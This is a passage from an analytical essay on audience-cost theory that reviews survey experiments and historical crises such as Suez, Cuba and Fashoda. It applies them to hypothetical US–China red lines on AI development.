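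*Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada, 2026) gives several reasons to doubt that rivals judge a leader's audience costs well. Historical work suggests that Khrushchev paid little attention to Kennedy's domestic position during the Cuban missile crisis. In Kai Quek's 2016 experiment on sunk costs, resolute participants were more likely to pay for a signal, but recipients found their threats no more credible. Keren Yarhi-Milo found in 2014 that experienced leaders rely more on their existing beliefs and intuitions than on an adversary's signals.

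### Americans judging a foreign leader

Takei and colleagues tested the question directly in October 2025, with 1,404 Americans recruited through Prolific, a website for online studies. In their story, set in 2035, Country A objects to an American military base in a neighbouring rival country. About half the respondents read that Country A's leader had threatened to remove the base by force unless the United States withdrew. The rest read a version with no threat. In both versions, the United States said it would keep the base, and Country A did nothing.

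The researchers randomly described Country A as a democracy or a dictatorship. They also varied its strength, its motives, the interests at stake and whether the dispute was in Europe or the Middle East. Without these details, respondents might have pictured a European country when they read "democracy" and a Middle Eastern one when they read "dictatorship".

Before learning the outcome, respondents said how likely Country A was to attack if the Americans stayed. Afterwards, they said whether they thought its people would approve of how their leader had handled the situation. The empty threat lowered this perceived approval by 28.6 percentage points overall, and the type of government made little difference:

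| Effect of a threat | Democracy | Dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the share who thought an attack was likely | +21.8 points | +23.7 points |
| Change in perceived approval after the leader backed down | −27.1 points | −30.0 points |

Neither difference between the two columns was statistically significant. The reported test for approval implies a margin of error of roughly 10 points, so the true penalty could still be about 7 points larger in democracies.

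The answers on approval don't show whether respondents thought the leader would be in danger. They might have expected a dictator's subjects to be as annoyed as voters but unable to act on it. When asked how likely an attack was, respondents took a dictator's threat as seriously as a democratic leader's, which partly answers this objection. But they may have believed the threats for reasons unrelated to domestic punishment, such as a leader's wish to protect a reputation abroad. The researchers did not vary how much Country A's public would mind a retreat, so they could not separate these reasons.

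Country A also did not carry out its threat in any version, so some of the expected disapproval may have been a belligerence cost. Takei and colleagues consider this irrelevant to whether outsiders recognise that audience costs exist. But it matters for lock-in, because a rival has to believe that backing down would hurt the leader more than fighting.

The respondents were also members of the public, whereas officials would decide how to respond to a real threat. The researchers chose the public because a small sample of officials might miss a small effect, earlier work had found that the public and elites judge resolve in similar ways, and public opinion influences officials. Sample size mattered less than they expected, since about 100 officials would probably have been enough to detect a drop of 28.6 points, though not to compare the two types of government. Officials also have intelligence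 reports and country specialists, which may help them judge a foreign public more accurately or may only give them more evidence for what they already believe.

### What politicians and experts infer

Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon surveyed members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, for *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (2018). Tying hands and sinking costs both influenced how the politicians and the public judged another state's resolve. The survey of politicians is better evidence that officials notice such signals than a survey of ordinary Americans would be.

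But the politicians differed considerably in how much they believed the signals, depending on their general outlook on foreign policy rather than their military or political experience. A president's vow might therefore persuade one faction in a rival government and not another, and a change in the rival's leadership could change its effect.

*How Do Observers Assess Resolve?* (Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo, 2019) reports a conjoint experiment, which varies many features of a situation at once to estimate the influence of each. Ordinary citizens paid most attention to a state's capabilities, its stakes in the dispute, its signals and its past actions. They also judged democracies to be less resolved than autocracies, the opposite of what the usual claim about democratic credibility predicts. A group of elite decision makers agreed.

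Takei and colleagues found no such gap, but the two results may be compatible. Their study compared how much a threat raised the expected likelihood of an attack. That increase could be the same for both types of government even if people thought democracies were less willing to fight to begin with. In the island example, a neighbour might correctly estimate the audience cost at 9 points but assume that sending the navy would lose a democratic president 20 points instead of 12. It would then expect the president to back down despite the vow.

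A rival can also recognise resolve and react badly to it. Chubb (2024), in *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation*, surveyed 799 foreign affairs experts in the United States, Britain, Australia and six other countries about an imaginary crisis with China. While the governments were handling the crisis in private, American experts were the most confident that China would back down. After learning how the Chinese public was reacting, experts in the United States, Britain and Australia were more likely than the others to raise their estimates of China's resolve.

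Audience-cost theory predicts this, but the experts' policy advice did not fit it. *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation* reports that Chinese publicity was more likely to make them favour a military response, or standing firm against economic punishment, than caution and compromise. These experts seem to have become more convinced of China's resolve and less willing to give way.

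Existing hostility may also influence how resolved people think a rival is. In a 2022 survey of 13,051 people in 11 countries, those who disliked China tended to think it more resolved (Chubb 2026, *Intuitive deterrence theorists…with feelings?*). Dislike predicted respondents' judgments of China's resolve about as well as their views of its military and economic strength did. The survey cannot show whether the dislike or the judgment came first. But if the people most convinced by China's threats are also those who most dislike it, they may be the least willing to compromise.

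### Retreat and bluster in China

Several experiments show that Chinese citizens judge their government's threats in some of the same ways as Americans. In a 2015 experiment, Quek and Johnston asked Chinese respondents about an imaginary conflict with Japan (*Can China Back Down?*, 2017). They tested five ways China's leaders could avoid using force. Approval rose above the baseline when leaders turned to economic sanctions instead, appealed to China's identity as a peaceful country, cited the cost of war to its development or accepted mediation by the United Nations. It fell when they gave way to American military threats.

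The first four results resemble the American findings on milder actions and appeals to the national interest. The fifth conflicts with *Untying Hands*, where counterthreats made backing down easier. Memories of earlier foreign coercion may make backing down more humiliating in China, though the experiment does not establish this.

Weiss and Dafoe (2019), in *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, ran two experiments in China on territorial and maritime disputes. One used an invented scenario, and the other reminded respondents of selected recent events. Respondents disapproved more of inaction when the government had explicitly threatened force. However, they approved of bluster, meaning vague threats that the government did not carry out.

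This goes further than Trager and Vavreck's American result on vague threats, because a government can apparently gain approval by talking tough and then doing nothing. A vague Chinese warning therefore gives a foreign government little evidence of resolve, since an irresolute leadership would also have a domestic reason to issue one.

Some Chinese respondents may have hesitated to criticise their government even in an anonymous survey. If they held back most when the government had behaved badly, the experiments would understate the penalty for an empty threat. The comparisons would still be informative if respondents were equally cautious in every version of the story.

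Takei and colleagues cite two further studies, by Li and Chen (2021) in China and by Smetana (2025) in Russia, as evidence that audience costs exist in dictatorships. They add that disapproval may not make a threat more credible where citizens cannot act on it in regular competitive elections. Weeks's distinction between regimes whose insiders can remove the leader and those whose insiders cannot matters here, because a Russian president might lose public approval over an empty threat without losing the support of anyone who could replace him.

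### Letting people protest

Public anger can endanger an autocrat if it brings people onto the streets. In *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China* (2013), Weiss argued that this danger makes anti-foreign protests a credible signal. Such protests are risky, and repressing them can hurt the regime, so foreign governments can learn from its decision to allow or prevent them.

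Suppose a leader in Beijing faces the same losses as the president in the island example, but censors hide the retreat from two thirds of the public. Backing down then loses him only 9 points, the same as when few voters noticed the broken threat, while fighting still loses him 12. If he has also allowed protests, and dispersing them would lose him another 4 points, backing down loses him 13, so fighting becomes the better choice. A rival that understands censorship would discount his speech but might take the protests seriously.

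The regime may also want to show that it can still control the anger. Chubb (2026), in *Authoritarian Public Opinion, Vividness, and International Crisis Signaling*, argues that vivid public outrage draws foreign attention to a threat, while the state's visible management of it reassures the rival that the threat is conditional. He reconstructs the 2012 crisis in which China seized Scarborough Shoal in the South China Sea, and concludes that a wave of online nationalism helped deter the Philippines from resisting.

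Reassurance of this kind weakens lock-in, because a government that can calm the public after the rival complies may also be able to calm it after backing down itself. Foreign observers may also misread why a government publicises a crisis. *Authoritarian Propaganda Campaigns on Foreign Affairs* considers whether the aim is to mobilise supporters, threaten rivals, distract the public or pacify it. An angry campaign in Chinese newspapers is therefore not necessarily a signal to another country.

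### Redefining a limit under censorship

Censorship should make a red line easier to redefine. A Chinese leader could remove the original speech from the news, keep experts from discussing it and publish only the estimates of American progress that fit the new definition, so fewer people would know about any broken threat. An American president's opponents, in contrast, could replay the speech. None of these experiments tested a redefined red line.

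The government can also use propaganda to defend a retreat that people have noticed. Weiss and Dafoe found that approval rose when official messages linked present restraint to future success. For example, Beijing could present its failure to enforce an AI limit as patience while Chinese companies caught up.

According to Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific*, the Chinese Communist Party has extensive means of controlling opinion, yet Beijing often says that popular nationalism limits its room for compromise. That claim would help Beijing in negotiations even if it were false. *Harnessing the Masses*, a dissertation on Chinese public opinion and international conflict, warns against exaggerating the state's influence, because citizens make their own calculations about a conflict. It also finds that support for hawkish policies can fade, which would make backing down easier even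 without censorship.

Censorship also works less well on senior officials, who may see the original intelligence on a rival's AI. Weeks argued that in many autocracies these are the people a leader most fears. If so, he needs to redefine the red line in a way they will accept.

### A limit declared in Washington or Beijing

Takei and colleagues asked Americans about a foreign challenger, so their study would apply fairly closely if Beijing declared a limit on American AI. It suggests that Americans would take a specific Chinese threat about as seriously as one from a democracy. Chubb's expert survey suggests that visible public anger in China would further raise American estimates of Beijing's resolve, but might also make American experts less willing to compromise. Beijing might struggle to produce such anger over AI, because a training run inside a foreign data centre is much harder to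 picture than a disputed shoal.

There is less evidence on how Beijing would interpret a limit declared by Washington, because none of these studies of perception sampled Chinese officials. If those officials resemble the observers in *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?*, they may assume that a democracy is reluctant to fight. A specific vow could help change their minds, but it could also make compliance politically harder, since giving way to American military threats was the one form of retreat that lowered approval in Quek and Johnston's experiment. That would violate one of the premises Slantchev identified in Fearon's argument, that coercion does not make it harder for the opponent to concede.

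Censorship could help Beijing comply without its own public finding out. But an American president who had publicly declared the limit would want voters to know that China was respecting it, and announcing this would make the concession harder to hide.

Beijing might find it easier to defend a bargain in which both sides gave something up. The Star's *Mainland Chinese see Taiwan positively, won’t retreat from US trade war* (2026) reports that researchers who surveyed 2,506 adults described the Chinese public as "ready to deal but not back down" on trade with the United States. *Geopolitics Guides Chinese Public Assessment of Neighbors* (2026) found that a plurality of Chinese respondents would support negotiating over China's claims in the South China Sea if the Philippines reduced its military cooperation with the United States. Neither survey asked about AI, but both suggest that Chinese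 leaders could more easily accept a limit on AI that also applied to American companies.

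## What historians find in crisis records

Historians use minutes, memoirs, tape recordings and diplomatic letters to investigate whether real leaders feared punishment for an empty threat, and whether the governments they threatened knew about that fear. Surveys about imaginary crises cannot answer these questions. Political scientists call the historians' method process tracing, which means following a decision step by step to see whether the supposed cause influenced it.

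If the president in the island example sends the navy, he may be avoiding the audience costs of backing down, or he may have always meant to fight. Cabinet minutes could settle the matter if they record him telling colleagues that he would have let the island go if he hadn't made the speech. The neighbour's records matter too, because if its officials discussed only the size of the fleet, then voters' likely anger at a broken vow played no part in their decision.

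This method partly avoids the selection effect, because a leader who escaped punishment may still have left a record of fearing it.

### Looking for a decisive case

Snyder and Borghard searched crises since 1945 for a "smoking gun" for audience cost theory and found no clear one. In such a case, the public would oppose military action, the leader would threaten it anyway and then back down, and the public would explicitly punish the leader for not following through. Since these voters never wanted the action, their anger could only be about the broken threat.

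The test is very demanding because, in the seven-country survey experiment, doves were the least inclined to punish a leader for backing down instead of following through. Hawks punished backing down more, but a historian can't easily tell whether a hawkish public objected to the broken threat or just wanted a war.

Without a decisive case, Snyder and Borghard turned to the crises that looked most favourable to the theory. They coded 54 crises involving the United States by how clear the threat was, and surveyed those of other democracies less formally. They then picked crises with a plain ultimatum or with signs that domestic opinion had trapped the leader. They found little sign of audience costs even in these, for four reasons:

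1. Leaders want to stay flexible, so they rarely make threats that commit them to anything new.
2. Voters care more about whether a policy is good than about whether the leader's words and deeds match.
3. Voters care about national honour whether or not the leader has threatened anyone.
4. Autocrats who receive a democracy's threats do not think about its domestic politics in the way the theory requires.

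Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing's 1977 study found that unambiguous ultimatums nearly always came from governments already resolved to fight, some of which only wanted an excuse to attack. Other leaders used threats partly to find out how far the opponent would go, and a leader who commits too early can't use that information.

A fourth point, from psychology, is that people tend to see an opponent as more united than it is and to explain its behaviour by its character instead of the pressures on it. A foreign government may therefore take a president's vow as a sign of hostility without considering how voters would react if he broke it.

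### Suez, 1956

In July 1956 Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the Suez Canal, which a British and French company had run. France secretly invited Israel to invade Egypt, which would give Britain and France a pretext for seizing the canal. Israel invaded on 29 October. Britain and France then gave both countries 12 hours to pull back ten miles from the canal, demanded that Egypt let British and French troops occupy positions along it, and threatened to use whatever force they needed. This was the clearest ultimatum among the threats that Snyder and Borghard studied.

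Egypt refused. British and French aircraft bombed its airfields, and a small force landed at the northern end of the canal. The United States then threatened to cut off Britain's access to dollars while the pound was weak, and Britain and France accepted a ceasefire on 6 November.

British voters had not wanted the ultimatum. In September, 49 per cent opposed threatening to send troops and 34 per cent were in favour. After the ceasefire, 53 per cent agreed with how the prime minister, Anthony Eden, had handled the crisis. In December, 53 per cent thought it had been right to stop the operation and 34 per cent thought it should have continued. Eden resigned in January because of his health, though some hawkish Conservatives may have encouraged him to go. His party increased its majority at the next general election. In France, satisfaction with the prime minister, Guy Mollet, rose from 29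 per cent in July 1956 to 39 per cent the following March.

Hardly anyone complained that Eden had said one thing and done another in the Suez crisis. Critics on the left attacked him for using force at all, and others attacked him for lying to Parliament about Israel's role. The hawks in his own party complained about the withdrawal, but they had wanted a hard line since before the ultimatum.

Eden did take some action, though, and voters may have given him some credit for a partial attempt. Snyder and Borghard reject this, citing Tomz's finding that the penalty grows once fighting has begun. But Lin-Greenberg's later experiment found that voters punish a leader less for taking a milder action than for taking none. Suez is good evidence that a leader can break a plain ultimatum and survive, but weaker evidence that British voters would have forgiven Eden for ignoring his own deadline.

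Nasser seems to have seen British democracy as a reason to doubt Britain's threat, the opposite of what Fearon's theory predicts. His adviser Mohammed Heikal recalled that Nasser saw film of a huge anti-war rally in Trafalgar Square and cancelled his plan to go into hiding and fight a guerrilla war. This fits Schultz's theory about opposition parties, because the Labour Party had publicly opposed the threat and so made it less believable.

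### Explaining a retreat

Eden could also say that he had given way to American opinion. That is one of the explanations that Snyder and Borghard take from Snyder and Diesing's study of how leaders limit the damage of backing down:

| What the leader can claim | Example |
|---|---|
| The opponent's act was not the kind the threat covered | The missiles are not offensive |
| The opponent gave up something else | Germany gained territory in Cameroon in exchange for Morocco |
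| The government carried out the threat in a cheaper way | It boycotted the opponent's Olympics |
| The response will come later or indirectly | It is increasing its defence budget |
| The loss is limited | Hitler said that this was his last demand |
| The leader deferred to neutral opinion | Eden deferred to President Eisenhower over Suez |
| The change followed rules, not force | The Saar held a plebiscite |

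A leader can also say that the case is unique and so sets no precedent. The last three claims in the table are easier to make if the opponent helps. Only the first claim is redefinition, because the others admit that the opponent did what the threat was meant to prevent.

Snyder and Borghard add that leaders can excuse backing down by citing changed circumstances, an excuse the survey experiments tested. For example, the Reagan administration dropped a threat against Nicaragua after learning that the Soviet Union was not sending Nicaragua MiG fighters. The condition for acting had never been met, so there was no broken promise to forgive.

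### The Iran hostage crisis

Unlike Eden, Jimmy Carter suffered heavy political damage after a threat he did not fully carry out. Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979 and took its staff hostage. On 17 April 1980, Carter announced new sanctions and said that if they failed, the only next step he could see was "some sort of military action". A week later he launched a rescue mission, but called it off before it reached the hostages. He described it as a humanitarian mission not directed against Iran, and he took no further military action. By June, 74 per cent of Americans rated his handling of the crisis negatively, and in November he lost the presidency to Ronald Reagan.

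The order of events makes it doubtful that Carter's broken threat turned voters against him. In late November 1979, 70 per cent of Americans opposed bombing Iran's main oil terminal even if Iran put the hostages on trial. By the middle of March 1980, a month before his threat, 60 per cent thought Carter should have taken stronger action. The public's impatience helped push him into making the threat. After the failed rescue, 70 per cent said he had been right to try and should try again. These voters would probably have turned against him even if he had made no threat.

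Snyder and Borghard found no one complaining directly that Carter's actions toward Iran fell short of his threats. They acknowledge that the polls never asked about this, which may explain some of the silence. Voters were also unhappy about the economy, and only 8 per cent said the hostage issue had been the main influence on their vote.

Iran responded to some of Carter's warnings but not others. Early in the hostage crisis, he warned Iran, partly in private, of grave consequences if it harmed the hostages or put them on trial, and he sent an aircraft carrier. Gary Sick, who worked on Carter's National Security Council, believed that Iran's leaders took this seriously. Carter's later public threat did not get the hostages released. Snyder and Borghard conclude that what Carter demanded mattered more than whether he demanded it in public.

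### The Sino-Indian War

The 1962 border war with China is probably the best case for lock-in since 1945. In Slantchev's account, publicity left Nehru unable to compromise. Snyder and Borghard agree that, of the Cold War crises in which a democracy carried out its threat, this one comes closest to lock-in, but they interpret it differently.

In September 1959 Nehru published the first of India's letters to China about the border. He portrayed China to Parliament as a bully and repeatedly mentioned the possibility of war. Indian troops later moved forward and threatened a road that China needed to control Tibet. In October 1962 China attacked, drove the Indian forces back and withdrew a month later.

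Nehru reportedly told a colleague, about a possible exchange of territory, "If I give them that I shall no longer be Prime Minister of India." Snyder and Borghard call the remark disingenuous, since Nehru was the founder of independent India and his opponents were weak. Process tracing is supposed to find remarks like Nehru's, but a politician who simply doesn't want to compromise may also tell a colleague that his hands are tied.

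According to the historian Neville Maxwell, public interest in India's border with China had died down by the end of 1960, when Nehru decided to send troops forward. Maxwell accepted that publicity had locked the government into its policy, but he argued that Nehru had set that policy himself. Nehru also expected India to win, and because the public heard no other assessment, it saw no reason to make concessions.

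The disagreement is partly about definitions. Indians were angry with China for taking land they saw as theirs, and there is little sign that they cared whether Nehru kept his word, so this was not an audience cost in the strict sense. Nehru may have faced the broader kind that Slantchev describes, which arises when the public grows more warlike, but it would have changed India's policy only if he had otherwise been willing to compromise.

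It is also unclear what China's leaders noticed. Slantchev thinks they believed that Nehru had committed himself to making no concessions. If he is right, China saw that Nehru could not back down and attacked for that reason. But Snyder and Borghard cite research on a 1959 meeting of the Chinese Politburo, which suggests that Mao Zedong did not understand India's pluralist politics and mistook criticism in Indian newspapers for government policy.

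### Trachtenberg's twelve crises

The historian Marc Trachtenberg went back further in *Audience Costs: An Historical Analysis* (2012). *Audience costs*, a set of university course notes that quotes his article at length, lists twelve crises, from the war scare of 1875 to Berlin and Cuba between 1958 and 1962. All involved great powers, including at least one democracy, and ended without war. In Slantchev's summary, Trachtenberg argued that democratic leaders do not create audience costs on purpose, that opponents ignore leaders' public commitments, and that other factors explain the outcomes better.

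Trachtenberg leaves out crises that ended in war. That suits a study of why threats succeed, but it makes his selection less useful for judging how often leaders lock themselves in. In Fearon's model, two locked-in governments go to war, so the selection excludes the crises in which lock-in would have done the most damage.

In 1898 a French expedition arrived at Fashoda, on the upper Nile, and challenged Britain's position there. During the crisis the British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, published his uncompromising correspondence with France. Trachtenberg thinks Salisbury probably hoped that the facts would calm people down, although publishing the correspondence looks like a deliberate attempt to make it harder for himself to back down. Publication led instead to many angry speeches, after which "even minor concessions could not now be made".

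Snyder and Borghard argue that the public was already furious about the French advance and that hard-liners in the cabinet were pressing Salisbury, who was inclined to be more flexible. So he had little freedom to give way even before he published anything, and he then lost more of it, apparently without meaning to.

Slantchev and Trachtenberg agree that France gave way because of British military moves, not the speeches or the published letters. They disagree about why France took the risk. Trachtenberg thought the French had irrationally forgotten how weak their position was. Slantchev finds this hard to believe, because French legislators had voted 477 to 18 to pay for the expedition. He thinks the French were gambling on Russian support that never came.

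In 1911, Germany's foreign secretary, Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, tried, at least to a limited extent, to stir up opinion at home to strengthen his bargaining position in a dispute over Morocco. His threats roused German nationalists. When Germany settled for territory elsewhere in Africa, the government, in Trachtenberg's words, "ended up paying a huge political price" for seeming to accept a humiliating defeat.

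This is the closest case in these histories to a leader who deliberately exposed himself to an audience cost and then suffered it. It also shows that an explanation from Snyder and Diesing's list can fail, because the territory in Cameroon did not satisfy the nationalists. But they might have resented the settlement even if Kiderlen-Wächter had kept quiet, so it is hard to say how much of the backlash his threats caused. Germany was also not the kind of democracy that the usual version of the theory describes.

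David Lloyd George, then Britain's chancellor of the exchequer, gave a speech at the Mansion House in London that Trachtenberg thought had "a major bearing" on the outcome. In Trachtenberg's view, Britain wanted to make clear that it would fight if Germany asked for too much, and was not trying to make its own retreat impossible. Slantchev replies that Trachtenberg gives no evidence that British public threats failed to influence Germany. A speech that warns an opponent can also make retreat harder, since a government will find it more difficult to abandon intentions it has announced in public.

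### What the critics' evidence assumes

Slantchev accepts that leaders often avoid clear public commitments, but he thinks this supports the theory, because leaders who could break a commitment without suffering for it would have no reason to avoid making one. He also finds Trachtenberg's first two claims hard to reconcile. If public commitments constrain leaders, opponents should take them seriously, but if they are worthless and opponents rightly ignore them, leaders need not be so careful about making them.

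The two claims are compatible if voters punish broken threats but foreign governments fail to foresee the punishment. A public threat would then expose the leader to a domestic penalty without deterring anyone, so a sensible leader would avoid making one. Slantchev objects that foreign governments would have to keep making the same mistake. Snyder and Borghard's psychological argument gives one reason why they might keep making this mistake.

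Leaders have other reasons for caution, and Slantchev himself lists several. A public threat can provoke the opponent into attacking, make it harder for the opponent to give way, or bring in other countries. Leaders' avoidance of public commitments is consistent with real audience costs, but it does not show that those costs are large.

The dispute over the 1946 Iran crisis shows that a historian's conclusion can depend heavily on which archives they use. Soviet troops stayed in northern Iran after the Second World War and left after the United States publicly objected. Trachtenberg credits vigorous American threats. According to Slantchev, Soviet documents show that Moscow decided to withdraw before the confrontation at the United Nations, because Iran had secretly agreed to an oil deal. Iran's parliament later rejected the deal, so the Soviet Union appeared to have backed down without getting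 anything in return. If Slantchev is right, the American threats had little to do with the withdrawal, even though they seem to have worked.

Slantchev's reply appeared in *Do audience costs exist?* (2012), a symposium in the journal *Security Studies*. In *Still Looking for Audience Costs*, Gartzke and Lupu (2012) shared the critics' doubts about the theory but found the critics' evidence unconvincing. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* cites Schultz's *Why we needed audience costs and what we need now* (2012) for the "dark matter" comparison, which rests on the selection effect. Levy (2012) also contributed to the debate with *Coercive Threats, Audience Costs, and Case Studies*.

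Snyder and Borghard had already answered part of the dark-matter argument. Audience costs can influence a leader only if there is some risk of incurring them, and leaders do sometimes fail to carry out threats. A leader who held firm for fear of punishment should have mentioned that fear to someone. Kennedy and his advisers did discuss it during the Cuban missile crisis, which is why the recordings are so valuable.

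### Kennedy's warning over Cuba

On 4 September 1962 Kennedy warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union put offensive ground-to-ground missiles in Cuba. He objected only to offensive weapons, which left the Soviet Union free to send defensive ones. His warning was closer to a standing limit than the other threats in these histories, because he issued it before he knew of any violation.

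Kennedy did not expect to have to enforce his warning. American intelligence considered a Soviet missile deployment in Cuba very unlikely, but Kenneth Keating, a Republican senator, had been publicising rumours of one. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later said that the administration had issued the warning "because of the requirements of domestic politics". The warning also came too late to influence Nikita Khrushchev's original decision to send the missiles.

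On 16 October Kennedy met his advisers to discuss the missiles. Snyder and Borghard quote the recordings mainly from the historian Sheldon Stern's transcriptions. Kennedy recalled saying a month earlier that the United States would not accept such missiles, and joked that he should have said "that we don't care". Turning serious, he said he thought "our risks increase" if the Soviets "go ahead and do it, and then we do nothing".

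This is good evidence that Kennedy's own words were on his mind. He evidently thought that ignoring the missiles would have been less risky if he had not spoken, but he did not say what the risks were. He may have meant punishment by voters, or he may have meant that Khrushchev would take his next warning less seriously, perhaps over Berlin. Only the first would be a domestic audience cost.

Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, was more explicit at the same meeting. He called the missiles "primarily a domestic political problem" and recalled the administration's promise: "We said we'd act. Well, how will we act?" He pointed out that the announcement had not committed the United States to an invasion, though the transcribers disagree about his exact words on this point. He suggested close surveillance, a naval blockade and a warning to the Soviet Union not to launch the missiles. McNamara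 treated the September statement as an obligation that the United States could meet without attacking Cuba.

### Words, stakes or opinion

Some of the discussion was about how the missiles would affect America's position in the world. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, worried that Cuba could blackmail other countries in Latin America. The president thought that doing nothing would make Cuba look like America's equal. In his televised speech on 22 October, he recalled the failure to stop aggression in the 1930s. These would have been reasons to act even if he had never given a warning.

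American voters also favoured a hard line on Cuba before September, and before the news of the missiles 70 per cent wanted tougher measures short of war. On 18 October Douglas Dillon, the treasury secretary, wrote that the Republicans might win the House of Representatives if the government let Cuba finish the missile bases. The day after President Kennedy's televised speech, his brother Robert told him that he would have been impeached if he had not acted, and the president agreed. It is unclear from either remark whether voters would have objected to Kennedy's failure to enforce his warning or only to the missiles themselves.

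Snyder and Borghard conclude that any audience costs depended on this earlier opinion. Hawkish voters pushed Kennedy into giving the warning and would have punished him for ignoring it. Snyder and Borghard seem right about the source of the pressure, but the warning could still have added to it. Kennedy's remark on 16 October suggests that the warning made inaction less attractive. His critics could also use it against him. Just before the speech, Senator Richard Russell urged him to invade, reminding him that he had warned the Soviets "time and again".

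Kennedy did not feel bound to invade Cuba. He argued that an invasion would strain the NATO alliance, whose members thought Americans were "slightly demented" about Cuba. He chose a blockade, which he called a quarantine, and demanded that the Soviet Union remove its missiles. Khrushchev removed them in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to remove obsolete American missiles from Turkey. Kennedy kept the second promise secret mainly because the allies might have doubted American protection if they had known about it. The secrecy also let American voters see him as a president who had enforced his limit, and his approval rose from 60 to 76 per cent.

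Kennedy's warning probably helped rule out doing nothing, but it was vague enough to leave almost every other response open. He could have said that the missiles were there to defend Cuba and so did not cross his line. He did not make this argument, perhaps because Keating and others would have ridiculed it and because he thought the missiles dangerous in any case.

### What Khrushchev noticed

Khrushchev's behaviour fits the theory less well. His foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, had told him that putting missiles in Cuba would "cause a political explosion" in the United States, but Khrushchev went ahead. He apparently expected Kennedy to keep quiet about the missiles until after the congressional elections in November. When Khrushchev publicly proposed trading them for the missiles in Turkey, no one around him considered that publicity would make the deal harder for Kennedy, according to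 his aide Oleg Troyanovsky.

Trachtenberg concluded that the more sophisticated Soviet officials understood American politics but that their government ignored what they knew. Slantchev calls his use of evidence selective, because he dismissed Gromyko's concern about Kennedy's domestic position but, when discussing the 1878 crisis, relied on a Russian ambassador who seemed unconcerned about the British government's. Slantchev has a point about consistency, but Gromyko's advice is poor evidence for audience costs. He gave it well before 4 September, when Kennedy had not yet made the promise he might break, so he was predicting anger about the missiles themselves.

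McManus's *Statements of Resolve* gives more support to the idea that adversaries pay attention. Using statistics and case studies, including one on the missile crisis, she finds that they consider domestic factors such as the president's popularity and the hawkishness of politicians who could block him. But this evidence mostly concerns whether a president is able to carry out a threat, which a rival could study without considering what would happen to a president who broke his word.

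### How often leaders lock themselves in

Leaders very rarely seem to lock themselves in on purpose. Snyder and Diesing found no threat that created a new commitment in the twentieth-century crises they studied. Snyder and Borghard found hardly any sign of the audience-cost mechanism in the most promising cases since 1945. Kiderlen-Wächter is the only leader in these accounts who clearly tried to inflame his own public to help him bargain, and even he settled without a war.

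Leaders more often lose some of their freedom by accident. Salisbury could not make small concessions after the speeches of 1898. The Russian government, although an autocracy, gave in to nationalist feeling in 1878 and refused concessions until it was isolated and close to war with Britain. In both cases the pressure came mostly from public anger at another country, and a leader who had promised nothing might have faced much the same.

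These cases do not reliably show how often public threats bind leaders. Researchers chose them because they were famous, well documented or favourable to the theory, and nobody has counted the public threats that leaders considered but did not make. The American cases may also be unusual, because a country much stronger than its opponent can often make believable threats even if voters would not punish its leader for backing down. In 1994, for example, Haiti's rulers gave way to Bill Clinton's threat of invasion although only 31 per cent of Americans supported intervening.

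There is the least evidence about limits declared long in advance. Snyder and Borghard chose to study threats that leaders made during a crisis, reasoning that a crisis shows that earlier commitments have failed. The Cuban missile crisis is a partial exception, but Kennedy's warning was only six weeks old when he learned that he would have to act on it, and congressional elections were three weeks away. Few presidents who inherit or half-remember an old red line would feel as much pressure from it.

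## Public limits crossed by degrees: Syria and Russia's warnings over Ukraine

Kennedy learned in a single morning in 1962 that the Soviet Union had put missiles in Cuba. A rival can also cross a limit so gradually that no single moment marks the crossing. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, compares this to a child told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in the water, then stands up, wades, and goes a little deeper. At each step he can argue that hardly anything has changed. Soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

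### Salami tactics and faits accomplis

According to Schelling, every commitment has a threshold below which it does not apply. No government would start a war because a few drunken soldiers wandered across its border. A rival can therefore test a commitment with a small trespass. If it meets resistance, the rival says the trespass was an accident; otherwise it carries on, and the first trespass becomes a precedent for a larger one. At each step the threatened response looks excessive, like going to war over a checkpoint after promising war over a province.

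Richard Maass adds in *Salami Tactics* (2021) that the rival usually acts first. Each slice is a fait accompli, a change the rival makes without the threatening government's consent. That government must then either accept the change or try to undo it. If undoing it means fighting, the government has to start the fight, even though it wanted to keep things as they were.

Maass used a game-theoretic model to identify five conditions that make salami tactics attractive: retaliation would do serious harm, the victim could not easily reverse the change, making the change takes few resources, the victim does not greatly fear further losses, and the aggressor expects to gain more later. His main example is the American annexation of Florida. President James Madison sent an agent to encourage a rebellion around Baton Rouge, then annexed the district in 1810. American forces took Mobile in 1813.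 In 1818 General Andrew Jackson seized nearly every remaining Spanish fort in Florida, and President James Monroe could say that Jackson had exceeded his orders. Spain feared that a war would destroy its collapsing empire, so it signed a treaty giving up Florida in 1819.

Maass cites a finding by the political scientist Dan Altman that since the First World War states have been about nine times more likely to gain territory by fait accompli than by coercive threat. The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (2018) reports that Altman counted 112 such seizures between 1918 and 2016.

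Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, found that two thirds of these land grabs targeted a grey area, such as an ambiguous stretch of border or an island between two countries. That figure alone does not show that vague lines fail more often than clear ones, because it leaves out the grey areas that nobody tried to seize. But Altman also found that seizures in grey areas were more likely to succeed without causing a war. In his account, each side in a crisis looks for ways to advance without openly firing on the other.

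Stating a red line more clearly may not be enough. In a briefing for NSI (2018), Altman called a clear declaratory policy "no panacea" and argued that tripwires are often better. A tripwire is a small force stationed where the rival would have to attack it to advance, like the Western garrisons in Berlin during the Cold War. It would be hard to set up anything similar against a rival that is accumulating computer chips.

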